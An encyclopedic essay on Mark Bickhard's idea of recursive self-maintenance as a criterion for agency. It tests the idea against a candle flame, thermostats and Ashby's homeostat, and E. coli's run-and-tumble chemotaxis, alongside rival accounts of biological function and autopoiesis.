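# Recursive self-maintenance as a criterion for agency

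## The candle flame: self-maintenance without alternatives

Recursive self-maintenance is a concept from the philosophy of biology and of mind. A system has this property when it helps to keep itself in existence, has more than one way of doing so, and selects among those ways as its conditions change. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, introduced the term as part of a theory of how living things come to represent the world. The concept also suggests a definition of an agent as a system that must keep doing something to exist, and that does different things depending on its situation. Other writers in this tradition use "autonomy" to mean a system's capacity to maintain its own existence by acting on itself and its surroundings, rather than freedom from supervision.

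Bickhard's usual starting point is a candle flame. A flame helps to keep itself burning, but burning is all it can do.

### Two ways of lasting

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, assumes that the world consists of processes, not inert stuff. On that assumption, change is normal, and the persistence of any pattern of activity needs explaining. He distinguishes two broad kinds of stability.

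An atom has energy-well stability, which means it keeps its organization until something strikes it with enough energy to break it up. Nothing has to happen in the meantime for it to persist. Rocks persist in the same way. A rock isolated from its surroundings and left to reach thermodynamic equilibrium (where all differences of temperature, pressure and concentration have evened out) is still a rock. Such things can last for cosmological timescales.

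A far-from-equilibrium system lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. If isolated, it runs down to equilibrium and ceases to exist. Often the upkeep comes entirely from outside. For instance, chemists who study self-organizing reactions pump fresh chemicals into a vat. Nothing that happens in the vat helps keep the pumps running, and the patterns in it vanish when the pumps stop.

Christensen and Bickhard point out in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* that a rock split at an arbitrary place becomes two smaller rocks. Each holds together as the original did, because a lattice of molecules needs no continuing work to sustain it. But a cell split the same way usually collapses into its biochemical constituents, because the cut interrupts the processes that held it together, which were part of the cell's own activity.

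### What the flame does for itself

A flame is far from equilibrium, like the reactions in the vat, but it helps keep itself that way. Its heat keeps the burning region above the temperature needed for combustion. The heat also melts wax at the top of the candle, which climbs the wick and vaporizes to supply fuel. Finally, it warms the surrounding air, which rises, carrying off waste gases and drawing in fresh oxygen. Each of these effects maintains a condition for further burning, which produces more heat.

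Bickhard calls such a system self-maintenant, a term he coined for a far-from-equilibrium process that contributes to the conditions it needs to persist. The word "contributes" has to be weak, because the flame makes neither the candle nor the oxygen. Bickhard notes in *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation* that the flame's convection also works only in an ordinary atmosphere and under gravity. A process is therefore self-maintenant only relative to some range of surroundings.

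What persists in a candle flame is an organization of activity, which the heat and convection help to sustain. The atoms in the flame change from moment to moment, and no sharp boundary divides it from its surroundings. If someone carries the candle across the room, it is still the same flame, though the air around it is different.

When the wax runs low, a candle flame has no second process for dealing with the shortage, and no means of switching to one if it had it. For this reason, Bickhard denies that a flame is recursively self-maintenant. A recursively self-maintenant system keeps maintaining itself as conditions change by selecting among different self-maintaining processes. It is called "recursive" because the system maintains its own property of being self-maintaining.

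In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard says that a recursively self-maintaining system must have more than one way to maintain itself and be able to switch between them. The switching must depend on some influence from the environment that tends to turn on the right process in the right circumstances. This dependence is called differentiation, meaning an internal difference that varies with the condition the system is in and can drive a selection. A signal that changes the system's activity in the appropriate way is enough, and it need not be a belief about the environment or any other kind of representation.

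Suppose that process P₁ keeps a system going in the set of conditions E₁, and process P₂ keeps it going in the set E₂. A system with only P₁ lasts in E₁ and perishes outside it. Bickhard calls such a system *adapted* to E₁. A system with both processes, and a switch that selects the one suited to the current conditions, can last anywhere in the union E₁ ∪ E₂. Bickhard calls it *adaptive* across that union. Having both processes would do little for a system that switched between them at random, because it would spend much of its time running the wrong one.

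A flame leans in a draught and shrinks when fuel is short. The small flame and the tall flame are more naturally described as two rates of the same burning than as two processes with the fuel supply as the switch between them. Shrinking also does nothing to restore the fuel supply. But the definition relies on a way of counting processes, and Bickhard offers examples of different processes more than a rule for telling them apart, so other cases will be harder to decide than the flame.

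Bickhard imagines a science-fiction flame that would qualify as recursively self-maintaining because it seeks out a new candle when the current one runs low. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) gives the real example of a bacterium that keeps swimming when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Swimming helps the bacterium maintain itself in the first case and tumbling helps in the second, and it switches between them as its conditions change.

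### From upkeep to function

Bickhard uses the flame to account for function, as well as to draw a contrast with bacteria. He thinks the need for upkeep explains how anything in nature comes to have a function, and so how some events come to be better or worse for a system than others.

A far-from-equilibrium system continues to exist only if something maintains the conditions it depends on. Some processes help to do that, some make no difference, and others do harm. Whether the helpful ones occur makes a real difference to the world, since it affects whether the system persists. Bickhard therefore says that a process *serves a function* for a system insofar as it contributes to that system's persistence. A heart's pumping serves a function because the body depends on circulation, but its thumping noise contributes nothing. Functions in this sense are relative to a particular system, so a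 process in a parasite can be functional for the parasite while harming its host.

People who say that a stopped heart is failing to do its job need the idea of *having* a function, which goes beyond serving one. Bickhard explains having a function through dependence. An organism can distribute food and oxygen only if its blood circulates, and the blood circulates only if something in the heart's position pumps it. The rest of the organism depends on this pumping, and in that sense pumping is the heart's function even when the heart has stopped.

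Bickhard argues that good and bad are asymmetric, so the physical basis for "better" and "worse" ought to be asymmetric too, and few distinctions in physics are. He picks the thermodynamic distinction between energy-well systems, which need no upkeep, and far-from-equilibrium systems, which cease to exist without it. Nothing counts as a rock doing well at being a rock, but a process inside a living body can succeed or fail at something on which the body's existence depends.

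This also allows for degrees of failure. Christensen and Bickhard compare heart failure and mild shortsightedness in a monkey. Heart failure stops fluid transport and therefore cell metabolism, on which every other process relies. Poor sight affects the coordination of movement, but the monkey may compensate by listening harder or watching how its companions react. One can measure how serious a dysfunction is by asking what else depends on the failed process.

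Many philosophers will object that this tries to get an "ought" out of an "is", which David Hume supposedly showed to be impossible. On the usual reconstruction of Hume's argument, a valid conclusion contains only terms that are already in the premises or that can be defined from them. Since a defined term can be replaced by its definition, factual premises yield only factual conclusions. Bickhard denies that every defined term can be replaced in this way. Mathematicians also use implicit definition, as David Hilbert did for geometry, where a set of axioms fixes the meaning of its terms through their relations to one another. This kind of definition doesn't supply a phrase that could replace the term. If Bickhard is right, this argument against his project fails, but that gives no reason to think that staying alight is in any sense good for a flame.

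Bickhard says that contributions count as functional relative to a system's stability, but he explicitly denies that stability is itself the norm. "Better" here means better for the system's continued existence, which leaves open whether that existence is a good thing.

### The rival account: functions from selection history

*Rethinking Biological Functions*, an essay on the Brains blog, lists two accounts of function that have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s. One is the causal-role account, on which a part's function is any causal role it plays within a complex system. This is close to Bickhard's view but much looser, because it also counts adding to its owner's weight as a function of the heart. Christensen and Bickhard also look at how a system works now, but they count only the roles that help maintain it as functions.

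Bickhard argues mainly against the selected-effects account, which he calls etiological. On this view, a part has a function because of its evolutionary history. Kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured ancestral kidneys for filtering blood. The account is attractive because it uses an ordinary causal process that biologists already study to explain how a kidney that filters nothing can still be *supposed* to filter.

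Bickhard objects to the selected-effects account of function with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A lion suddenly comes into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. Its heart pumps and its kidneys filter, but because it has no ancestors, the account implies that none of its organs has a function. Millikan, who defends the account, accepts this result. Bickhard takes it to show that functions, on this account, are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects, since the two lions behave identically even though only the zoo lion's organs have functions.

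The lion example is not obviously a problem for Millikan. Many legitimate properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its origin, and nobody concludes that being genuine is an illusion. Christensen and Bickhard concede that whether the problem is crucial depends on whether one thinks functions ought to be causal properties.

Their other argument does not rely on duplicates. Before selection can favour a new trait, the trait must already do something useful for the organism that has it. "Useful" looks like a normative word, so the selected-effects account seems to presuppose, at the start of every selection history, what it was meant to explain. Bickhard had put a version of this argument as a regress in 1993. If we trace functions back through earlier functions, we must reach some earliest system whose functions have no such history. A defender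 of selection can reply that early usefulness is only a raised chance of surviving and reproducing, a plain fact with nothing normative about it. But the defender then grants that organisms stand in the relation Bickhard calls serving a function before any selection has taken place. The remaining dispute is over how much of the ordinary notion of function this relation captures.

Probably not everything that helps a system persist serves a function. A limp that keeps a soldier out of a fatal battle contributes to his persistence, but it would be strange to say that this is what the limp is for. An account based on selection history easily excludes such accidents. Bickhard acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and defers it to later work. Christensen and Bickhard also allow selection history some part in explaining what it is for an organ to *have* a function, but they claim it cannot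 be the foundation. For a criterion of agency, an account based on present contributions has the advantage of applying to systems with no ancestors. Bickhard mentions an animal assembled in a laboratory, whose heart would serve a function from the first beat.

### Do flames and storms have functions?

If contributing to a system's upkeep is enough to have a function, then functions exist where few biologists would look for them. The flame's convection has the function of supplying it with oxygen. A hurricane's winds also have a function, because they draw in the warm, moist air that drives them. One might take this as a sign that the account is wrong.

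Bickhard accepts that a candle flame has a form of autonomy. He treats self-maintenance and recursive self-maintenance as the low end of a graded scale of autonomy that has no upper limit, and he places a flame very near the bottom. In 1993 he extended his account of function to auto-catalytic molecules, which promote the formation of more molecules like themselves, though he remarked that such cases are usually rather trivial. He holds that a flame as a whole can serve a function for itself, but that it is too simple to have parts with functions.

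Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, defend the same position against a developmental psychologist who had drawn the decisive boundary between living and non-living systems. They consider the boundary between energy-well and far-from-equilibrium systems more basic, and it puts flames and animals on the same side. They write that a flame is normative without being an agent, and that a self-maintaining system has "a normative stake in its own existence".

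That last phrase goes too far, at least for flames. Villalobos and Ward (2015) observe in *Living Systems* that a candle flame depends selectively on its surroundings. Oxygen keeps it alight, nitrogen dioxide would too, and argon makes no difference. But this is no reason to say that the flame seeks oxygen or that oxygen appears valuable to it. They are arguing against enactivism, a family of theories on which living things bring forth a world that has meaning for them, and they raise the same doubt about a bacterium's dependence on sugar. The objection doesn't affect Bickhard's basic notion of function, which says only that some effects of a process help the process continue. A stake suggests a point of view from which continuing matters, and nothing about melting wax gives the flame one.

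In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno Bergareche (2009) keep the link between function and self-maintenance but tighten the conditions. They reserve functions for systems that are both closed and differentiated, of which living systems are the most typical example. A system is differentiated if distinct parts make distinct contributions, and closed, roughly, if those parts depend on one another for their upkeep. Later work develops this second idea as closure of constraints. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) hold that a trait has a function when it helps to maintain an organization that in turn maintains the trait. A heart fits this well, since it drives the circulation that feeds its own muscle. The flame seems not to fit, because it has several effects but no separate parts that produce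 them and maintain one another.

It is debatable how firmly this excludes the flame. The fire drives the column of rising air that feeds it, and the burning wick melts the wax that supplies it. Described in enough detail, the candle begins to look like a small set of mutually dependent parts. Mossio and his colleagues need a principled way to tell when a part is distinct, much as Bickhard needs one for processes. The answer does not affect whether flames are agents. If they have no functions, they fail an earlier requirement for agency. Even if they do have functions, Bickhard denies that they are agents because they cannot select.

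### Where the idea came from

The concept took about twenty years to reach this form. By Bickhard's own account, his 1973 work, which he took up again in a 1980 monograph, used the theory of abstract machines and contained no thermodynamics. He imagined two simple machines, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs, and called one the system and the other its environment. The system can "recognize" a sequence of inputs, in the technical sense, by ending up in a particular final state. But because its own outputs helped to produce those inputs, recognition is a kind of interaction. He already claimed that every living system knows in this sense.

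A second 1980 publication added the idea that a system's indications of what it could do next might be true or false, and so might count as a simple form of representation. Bickhard later gave up abstract machines because they could not capture timing. His 1993 paper added far-from-equilibrium systems to his account, along with the terms "self-maintaining" and "recursively self-maintaining". He took the example of the swimming and tumbling bacterium from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who used it in a 1974 essay on evolution and knowledge.

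Wayne Christensen developed a closely related concept of autonomous systems independently of Bickhard. He refined it with John Collier and Cliff Hooker, drawing on earlier work on metabolism and repair, ecosystems, and what makes a thing cohere as a unit. When Christensen and Bickhard worked together, they chose "autonomy" as the umbrella term for convenience and described the remaining differences from self-maintenance as minor.

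Both lines resemble autopoiesis and are easily confused with it. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used that word for the way a living system continually produces itself, through a network of processes that make the components the network depends on. The organization forms a closed circle, although, as Villalobos and Ward stress, matter and energy still pass through it. Self-maintenance in Bickhard's sense does not require a system to produce its components, just as a flame does not produce its wick. He is concerned with the system's relation to the thermodynamic conditions it needs. In 2016 Bickhard objected that autopoiesis, being an all-or-nothing matter of self-construction, cannot account for change within a system, and so cannot accommodate learning, development or adaptation. He cites Ezequiel Di Paolo, himself an enactivist, for a similar point. Di Paolo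 responded to the problem by adding a graded property, "adaptivity", which Bickhard regards as grafted on. This seems a little ungenerous, since recursive self-maintenance also adds a condition to a simpler one. But Bickhard's addition does grow out of the original idea, because a system that must keep certain conditions in place can do so in one way or in several.

### Five questions for other cases

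Bickhard nowhere gives a checklist. The following list is a reconstruction from his definitions, and its last item goes somewhat beyond them.

1. Is the system far from equilibrium, so that it would cease to exist if isolated?
2. Does its own activity help it to persist?
3. Has it more than one process that does so?
4. Does it select among those processes by differentiating the conditions in which each one works?
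5. Does its switching machinery last long enough to do the selecting, and who or what maintains that machinery?

The flame passes the first two questions and fails the third, so it has nothing to select and no switch to maintain. The fifth question comes from a gap in the 1993 definition, which requires a switch but doesn't specify how durable it must be. Christensen and Bickhard say that cells have an "infrastructure" that lets them convert energy into useful forms and respond flexibly to disturbance. Bickhard adds in a footnote that the components of a living system are themselves open processes that change more slowly than the whole. If so, a switch inside a cell also needs upkeep, while a device may not have to maintain a switch that an engineer installed.

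## The thermostat and Ashby's homeostat: regulation without self-maintenance

A room thermostat depends on a switch that somebody else built. In older mechanical models, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the room cools until it closes a contact and turns the heater on. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the heater goes off. The strip's different shapes in cold and warm rooms provide differentiation, and selection follows because the shape determines whether the heater runs.

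The thermostat also achieves homeostasis, holding a variable within limits against disturbance. But its own existence doesn't depend on that variable. If the heater breaks down in January, the house gets cold, but the thermostat remains undamaged, with its contact closed. Whoever last turned the dial chose its set point. On Bickhard's account of function, keeping the room at 20 degrees may serve a function for the people who live there, but not for the thermostat.

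Some regulators are more exposed to their own failures. An autopilot, for example, may be destroyed in a crash if it fails to keep an aeroplane level. This does not mean that it keeps itself in existence, since it would last for years in a hangar with the power off. It has energy-well stability, like a rock, and level flight only protects it from an accident. A flame that stops melting wax goes out without any accident.

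### A machine that changes its own settings

Ashby (1952) pointed out in *Design for a Brain* that an autopilot with reversed connections would make every roll worse, and would keep doing so. He wanted to know how a brain could be a machine and yet recover from this kind of mistake. As evidence that brains do recover, he cited an experiment by Marina, who detached the muscles that turn a monkey's eye inwards and outwards and reattached them the wrong way round. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together.

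Ashby describes survival in terms of essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within certain limits for an animal to live. He considers behaviour adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. In 1948 he built a machine called the homeostat to show how a mechanism could arrive at stabilizing behaviour that nobody had specified in advance.

The homeostat consists of four units, each with a pivoting magnet. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on where the magnet is pointing. The unit converts this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from its central position.

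Each unit sends its current to coils that act on its own magnet and the other three. Before reaching a coil, the current passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets how much of it gets through. The magnets' positions change the currents, and the currents move the magnets, forming the fast feedback loop. Under some settings, the currents return a displaced magnet to the centre. Under others, they push it further out, and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

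A slower loop changes the settings. When a magnet reaches about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and drives a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position brings in different components, which alter the direction and strength of the currents arriving at that unit. Ashby took the components' values from a published table of random numbers, so he did not design any position to be the right one. The switch keeps stepping until a setting brings the magnet back within the limit, at which point the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. Each of the four units has its own stepping switch, so there are 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings.

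In one demonstration, Ashby let a single unit act on itself and then reversed the polarity of the connection. The magnet swung away from its center, the switch took one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the polarity again, the next three settings failed and the fourth was stable.

He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. For instance, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made a previously stable arrangement of three units unstable, and the switches stepped until the magnets settled. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

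Ashby called systems of this kind ultrastable. His formal definition requires the system to be "absolute", which means that its present state determines what it does next, and to contain many step-functions, which are variables that keep one value for a while and then jump to another. In the homeostat these are the positions of the stepping switches, and a jump occurs when a magnet reaches what Ashby calls a critical state. A pattern of behaviour that leads to a critical state causes its own replacement, while other patterns persist. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes another of Ashby's definitions, which describes the same idea in terms of the two loops. A fast feedback connects the organism with its environment, and a much slower, intermittent one changes how the organism reacts whenever certain variables pass their limits.

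### Why a setting has to hold still

The slow loop has to be slow because the magnet is still far from the centre when the switch reaches a new position, and even a good setting needs time to bring it back. If the switch stepped again immediately, it would skip good settings as well as bad ones, but if it waited too long, a bad setting could do serious damage before the next trial. Ashby therefore added a device that let the switches move only about every two or three seconds.

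He had a more general argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a pharmacologist finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day, and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight, but it must also have stayed constant throughout the first day, or the results would not have been so regular. In a deterministic system, a change from one regular behaviour to another requires some variable that stays constant, changes, then stays constant again.

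Any switch that selects between processes, including one in a cell, must therefore change more slowly than those processes. The homeostat easily meets this requirement because its stepping switches are metal mechanisms that stay where they stop.

### How long adaptation takes

Ashby saw that trial and error of this kind would be hopeless for anything the size of a brain. To show why, he imagined a system of N variables, each with an independent probability p of becoming stable in any second. He then compared three ways the whole system might become stable. The times below are for N = 1,000 and p = 1/2.

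| How the variables become stable | Average time | Time when N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Each independently, in parallel | of the order of 1/p | a few seconds |

The book gives eight minutes and half a second for the last two rows, but those figures don't follow from Ashby's formulas. He seems to have multiplied by one half where he should have divided by it. His estimate for the parallel case is also rough, because the system has to wait for the slowest of the thousand variables, which would take about eleven seconds on average. None of this affects his conclusion, since the errors are tiny compared with the gap between half an hour and 10²⁹¹ centuries.

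Piecemeal adaptation is fast only if the parts that have already succeeded stay as they are while the others adapt. Ashby compares this to the growth of a crystal, in which each molecule joins whenever it happens to be in the right position and then stays there. If billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same moment, no visible crystal would ever form.

The four-unit homeostat has no such protection, because every unit acts on every other. If it adapts to one environment and then to a second, it loses the first adaptation and has to start over when returned to the first environment. Ashby contrasts this with a child, who can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two. To address this, he studied systems whose parts affect one another only some of the time.

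The loss of old adaptations matters for recursive self-maintenance because it leaves the homeostat without a stock of solutions matched to conditions, which Bickhard's bacterium has. The homeostat's relay detects that a magnet has moved too far, but the signal doesn't indicate which setting would bring the magnet back.

One of Ashby's experiments shows the difference. He reversed a commutator by hand from time to time, so that the machine alternated between two environments. The stepping switch moved until it reached a setting that was stable in both, then stayed there. In Bickhard's terms, the homeostat was now *adapted* to the two environments together but not *adaptive* across them, because it used a single process in both.

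### Where the limits come from

A person chose the homeostat's 45-degree limit, just as a person chooses the setting on a thermostat's dial. Ashby acknowledged this, and showed how easily an outsider can change an ultrastable system's goal by controlling the signal it receives. Suppose the system always settles on behaviour that keeps its variables between 0 and 10, and it receives the signal 5*a* − 20 from some outside quantity *a*. It will then hold *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the signal to 5*a* + 5, the same system will hold *a* between −1 and 1.

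Ashby says that an animal's critical states, which trigger a change of behaviour, must lie inside the extreme limits of its essential variables, so that its behaviour changes before it dies. This relation can fail. He describes a seven-year-old girl who was otherwise healthy but could not feel pain. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The girl could move away, but the damage to her skin did not make her do so.

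Ashby's example of an organism in which the relation holds is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube attached to a surface. The biologist H. S. Jennings directed a stream of carmine particles at one. At first it kept feeding, then it bent to one side. When that failed, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, which threw the particles off. When the particles kept coming, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, which protected it but stopped it feeding. Eventually it broke its attachment and swam away to make a new tube elsewhere. Nobody had found step-functions in *Stentor*, so Ashby had to assume that it contains something like them. If he was right, it is both ultrastable and self-maintaining, while the homeostat is only ultrastable.

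### The dispute over Ashby's place in autonomy theory

Ashby wrote that a system as active and complex as the brain, if it worked on his principle, would be "self-preserving". Later writers disagree about whether he was an early theorist of biological autonomy, as that phrase suggests. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who added adaptivity to the theory of autopoiesis, is among those who build on ultrastability. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) describes Ashby's framework as abstract and short on detail, but "thoroughly relevant today". Tom Froese and John Stewart made a stronger connection in their 2010 paper *Life after Ashby* by interpreting autopoiesis itself in Ashby's terms, and they found conceptual limits in the theory on that reading.

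Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, reply that the two theories rest on incompatible assumptions. On the history, they think Froese and Stewart rely on a few similarities of wording and a couple of quotations. For example, Maturana did use the word "ultrastability" in 1970, but to describe the nervous system, not the organism as a whole.

Their theoretical objection, which is more important here, is that Ashby's framework describes only how the states of fixed components change. The homeostat has the same magnets, coils and switches after it adapts as it had before. A living cell's components come and go, and the cell's own activity produces them. Bich and Arnellos borrow the embryologist Paul Weiss's distinction between a system's operation and its maintenance. In a cell, each component's activity contributes to both the operation and the maintenance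 of the others. Ashby's theory covers only operation, so it leaves out production. Bich and Arnellos also hold that autopoiesis is intrinsically unstable and can occur only where components transform one another as molecules do. If so, no arrangement of magnets could be autopoietic, however well it regulated itself.

This objection seems right about autopoiesis, but Bickhard's criterion never required a system to produce its components, so the fixed magnets aren't enough to disqualify the homeostat. The objection's point about instability does apply to Bickhard's criterion, because nothing in the homeostat would fall apart if its activity stopped.

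Ultrastability may still help describe how a living thing comes to select one process over another. Ashby's definition doesn't specify what a system is made of or how it lasts, which is why he could apply it to *Stentor* as well as to his own machine. But his method follows a fixed list of variables through their changes of state. It therefore suits an animal learning to avoid an electric shock, whose relevant parts stay much the same throughout, better than a cell that is replacing the parts that do the switching.

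### Applying the five questions

The answer to the first question, whether the system would cease to exist if isolated, depends on what counts as the system. The metal and glass of a thermostat or a homeostat would survive isolation. The electrical activity in a homeostat would not, because it needs a continuous supply of power. But this activity does nothing to maintain that supply, just as the chemical patterns in a vat do nothing to run the external pumps that feed it. The answer to the second question, whether the system's own activity helps it to persist, is therefore no for both devices.

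A stable setting in the homeostat contributes to its own persistence, but it is not self-maintaining in Bickhard's sense. The setting keeps the magnets near the centre, and as long as they stay there, the relay stays open and the setting remains. Bickhard's definition applies only to far-from-equilibrium processes, however, and the setting is just the position of a stepping switch, which stays the same even with the power off.

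Both devices also fail the third question. The homeostat has 390,625 combinations of settings, but none of them helps keep it in existence. The fourth question is about selection among self-maintaining processes, so neither device can strictly pass it, although both have part of what it requires. The thermostat differentiates cold from warm and responds appropriately to each. The homeostat has far more settings to select from, but its selection is blind. On the fifth question, the switching machinery in both devices lasts long enough to do its work, but manufacturers and owners do any maintenance it needs.

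The homeostat has one feedback loop that regulates the magnets and another that changes how the first one works. This is recursion of a kind, but it is not recursive self-maintenance, because the first loop doesn't maintain the system. Adding a third loop to adjust the 45-degree limit would not change that.

A different modification would bring the homeostat closer to self-maintenance. If it were rewired so that its power stayed on only while the magnets were near the centre, with a short delay to allow for trials, a lasting runaway would shut it down and a stable setting would help keep the current flowing. The electrical activity would then help maintain a condition it needs to continue, as could also happen in robots built on homeostatic principles. The hardware would still not depend on that activity, so an operator could restore the power after a shutdown and find every part intact.

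## E. coli: choosing between swimming and tumbling

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It swims with about six thin, helical filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work independently and the cell tumbles, jerking about without getting far. It then runs again in a new direction.

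Bickhard's sugar-seeking bacterium is a simplified version of chemotaxis (movement steered by chemicals) in *E. coli*. The simplification leaves out what the cell responds to and how loosely its response depends on food, both of which matter for his criterion.

### Runs and tumbles

In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published measurements from a microscope that automatically followed individual cells. Thomas Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce one of their tracks, in which a normal cell swam at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second and made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, or just over 1.1 seconds for each run and the tumble after it. Berg's 1988 review, *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gives averages of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 seconds for a tumble. *Distribution of reorientation during bacterial tumbles* uses about 1,200 of the tumbles that Berg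 and Brown recorded and puts the average tumble at 0.14 seconds. Both durations vary at random, and short runs are more common than long ones.

After a tumble, the cell's new direction still depends partly on its old one. The BioNumbers entry *Changes in direction from run to run* gives an average change of 58 degrees, with a spread of 40 degrees. If the new direction were completely random, the average would be 90 degrees.

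Berg and Brown also tracked a mutant incapable of chemotaxis, which made a single run in 7.2 seconds. BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium* quotes their conclusion that differences in behaviour between strains and between surroundings lay chiefly in the lengths of the runs. ("Twiddle" was their word for a tumble.)

### How longer runs add up

In a uniform liquid, a normal cell wanders at random. If the liquid contains a gradient of an attractant, a chemical that the cells gather around, runs that happen to go up the gradient become longer, while those that go down it stay about the same length.

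To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a cell can move only straight up or straight down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second. Its upward runs last 1.2 seconds, its downward runs last 1 second, and it tumbles for 0.1 seconds after each run. One run in each direction takes it 24 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 4 micrometres in 2.4 seconds, including the tumbles. The cell therefore drifts up the gradient at about 1.7 micrometres per second, even though half of its runs go down it.

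Berg reports the same figure from a much more realistic simulation, which is three-dimensional and includes Brownian motion, the random jostling of the cell by water molecules. A hundred simulated cells, each followed for ten minutes, drifted at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, or about 8% of their swimming speed. The exact match is a coincidence, because in three dimensions most runs point partly sideways, so the runs that point most directly up the gradient have to lengthen by more than a fifth to give the same drift. The simulation also assumed the best possible sensitivity to the gradient, so its result describes a well-tuned cell rather than a measurement of real ones. At that speed a cell climbs a millimetre, about a thousand times its own width, in ten minutes. Progress is uneven, however, and in one simulated track of 35 runs, two long runs accounted for most of the climb.

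### Comparing now with a few seconds ago

*E. coli* finds its way up a gradient by comparing concentrations over time. A larger animal might compare the concentrations at its two ends, but this would not work for *E. coli*, because a swimming cell absorbs more molecules at its front than at its rear whichever way it is going. Every direction would therefore appear to lead up the gradient.

Brown and Berg showed in 1974 that E. coli responds to changes in concentration over time, even without a spatial gradient. They put cells in a uniform solution where an enzyme steadily produced glutamate, an attractant. The concentration rose equally everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, but all the runs became longer. When the enzyme slowly destroyed glutamate instead, the runs stayed at their usual length.

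Berg and his colleagues later measured how far back the comparison goes. They fixed a cell to a glass surface by one flagellum, so the motor spun the whole cell, and released a brief pulse of attractant beside it. The probability of counterclockwise rotation rose quickly, returned to normal after about a second, then fell below normal for about three seconds before recovering. On a graph, the rise and the dip have equal areas.

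The response to small stimuli is linear, so this one curve predicts how the cell will respond to any gentle change. Let *c*(*t*) be the concentration of attractant at time *t*, and let *K*(*s*) be the height of the curve *s* seconds after a pulse. The shift in the probability of counterclockwise rotation is then proportional to

∫₀⁴ *K*(*s*) *c*(*t* − *s*) d*s*.

*K* is positive for the most recent second, negative for the three seconds before that, and has a total area of zero, so a steady concentration has no effect, however high it is. The cell roughly takes the average concentration over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. If the concentration is rising by 1 unit per second, the two averages equal the concentrations half a second ago and two and a half seconds ago, so they differ by 2 units.

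This timing suits a very small swimmer. Molecules reach the cell at random, so a sample much shorter than a second would be too noisy to use. A much longer sample would span several tumbles and so reflect directions the cell was no longer swimming in. Longer runs would not solve this, because Brownian motion can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

### From receptor to motor

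In 1988 Berg wrote that biologists knew relatively little about the fast part of this comparison. They have since traced it through a short chain of proteins. Receptors in the cell membrane control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it picks up phosphate groups and passes them to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate diffuses to the flagellar motors and binds to them, which makes clockwise rotation, and therefore tumbling, more likely. A third protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the signal soon fades unless CheA renews it.

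When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries a phosphate. The motors then keep turning counterclockwise for longer, which extends the current run.

The slow part of the comparison depends on two more enzymes. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity, and CheB removes them. CheB works faster when CheA is active. When an attractant lowers CheA's activity, CheB removes fewer methyl groups while CheR keeps adding them, until CheA's activity returns to its usual level. The cell then tumbles at its usual rate, even though there is more attractant than before. The number of methyl groups on the receptors thus reflects the concentration a few seconds ago.

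Experiments on mutants confirm these separate roles. Cells without CheR and CheB show the usual rise after a pulse of attractant, but not the dip that normally follows. In cells with defective CheZ, the whole response takes about ten times as long.

The two parts of the pathway are easier to tell apart when experimenters change the concentration suddenly and by a large amount. The motors respond fully within about 0.2 seconds but can take several minutes to return to normal. Free-swimming cells never meet such abrupt changes, because diffusion smooths them out, but the cells are sensitive to very slight changes. Berg estimates that one more occupied aspartate receptor, out of an assumed 600, temporarily raises the probability of counterclockwise rotation by about 0.1.

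### Does the cell select between two processes?

*E. coli* seems to pass all five questions. It is far from equilibrium, and swimming helps it get the food it needs. It can run or tumble, and the Che pathway affects which it does. The cell also makes its own receptors and Che proteins. These last much longer than any single run, which is a requirement for a switch.

The biology requires two changes to Bickhard's description. Bickhard says in *Function, Anticipation, Representation* that the bacterium must differentiate "up the gradient" from "down the gradient". The glutamate experiment shows that it instead detects whether attractant has been rising over the last four seconds. In an ordinary gradient, a rise usually means that the cell is heading upwards, so this is good enough to steer by.

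A gentle fall in sugar concentration doesn't trigger tumbling in *E. coli*, although Bickhard also says in *Interactivism* that swimming down a sugar gradient does. The bacterium tumbles as often as usual. Only a rise has an effect, making the current run less likely to end soon. The pathway changes the probability of swimming or tumbling but never determines which one occurs.

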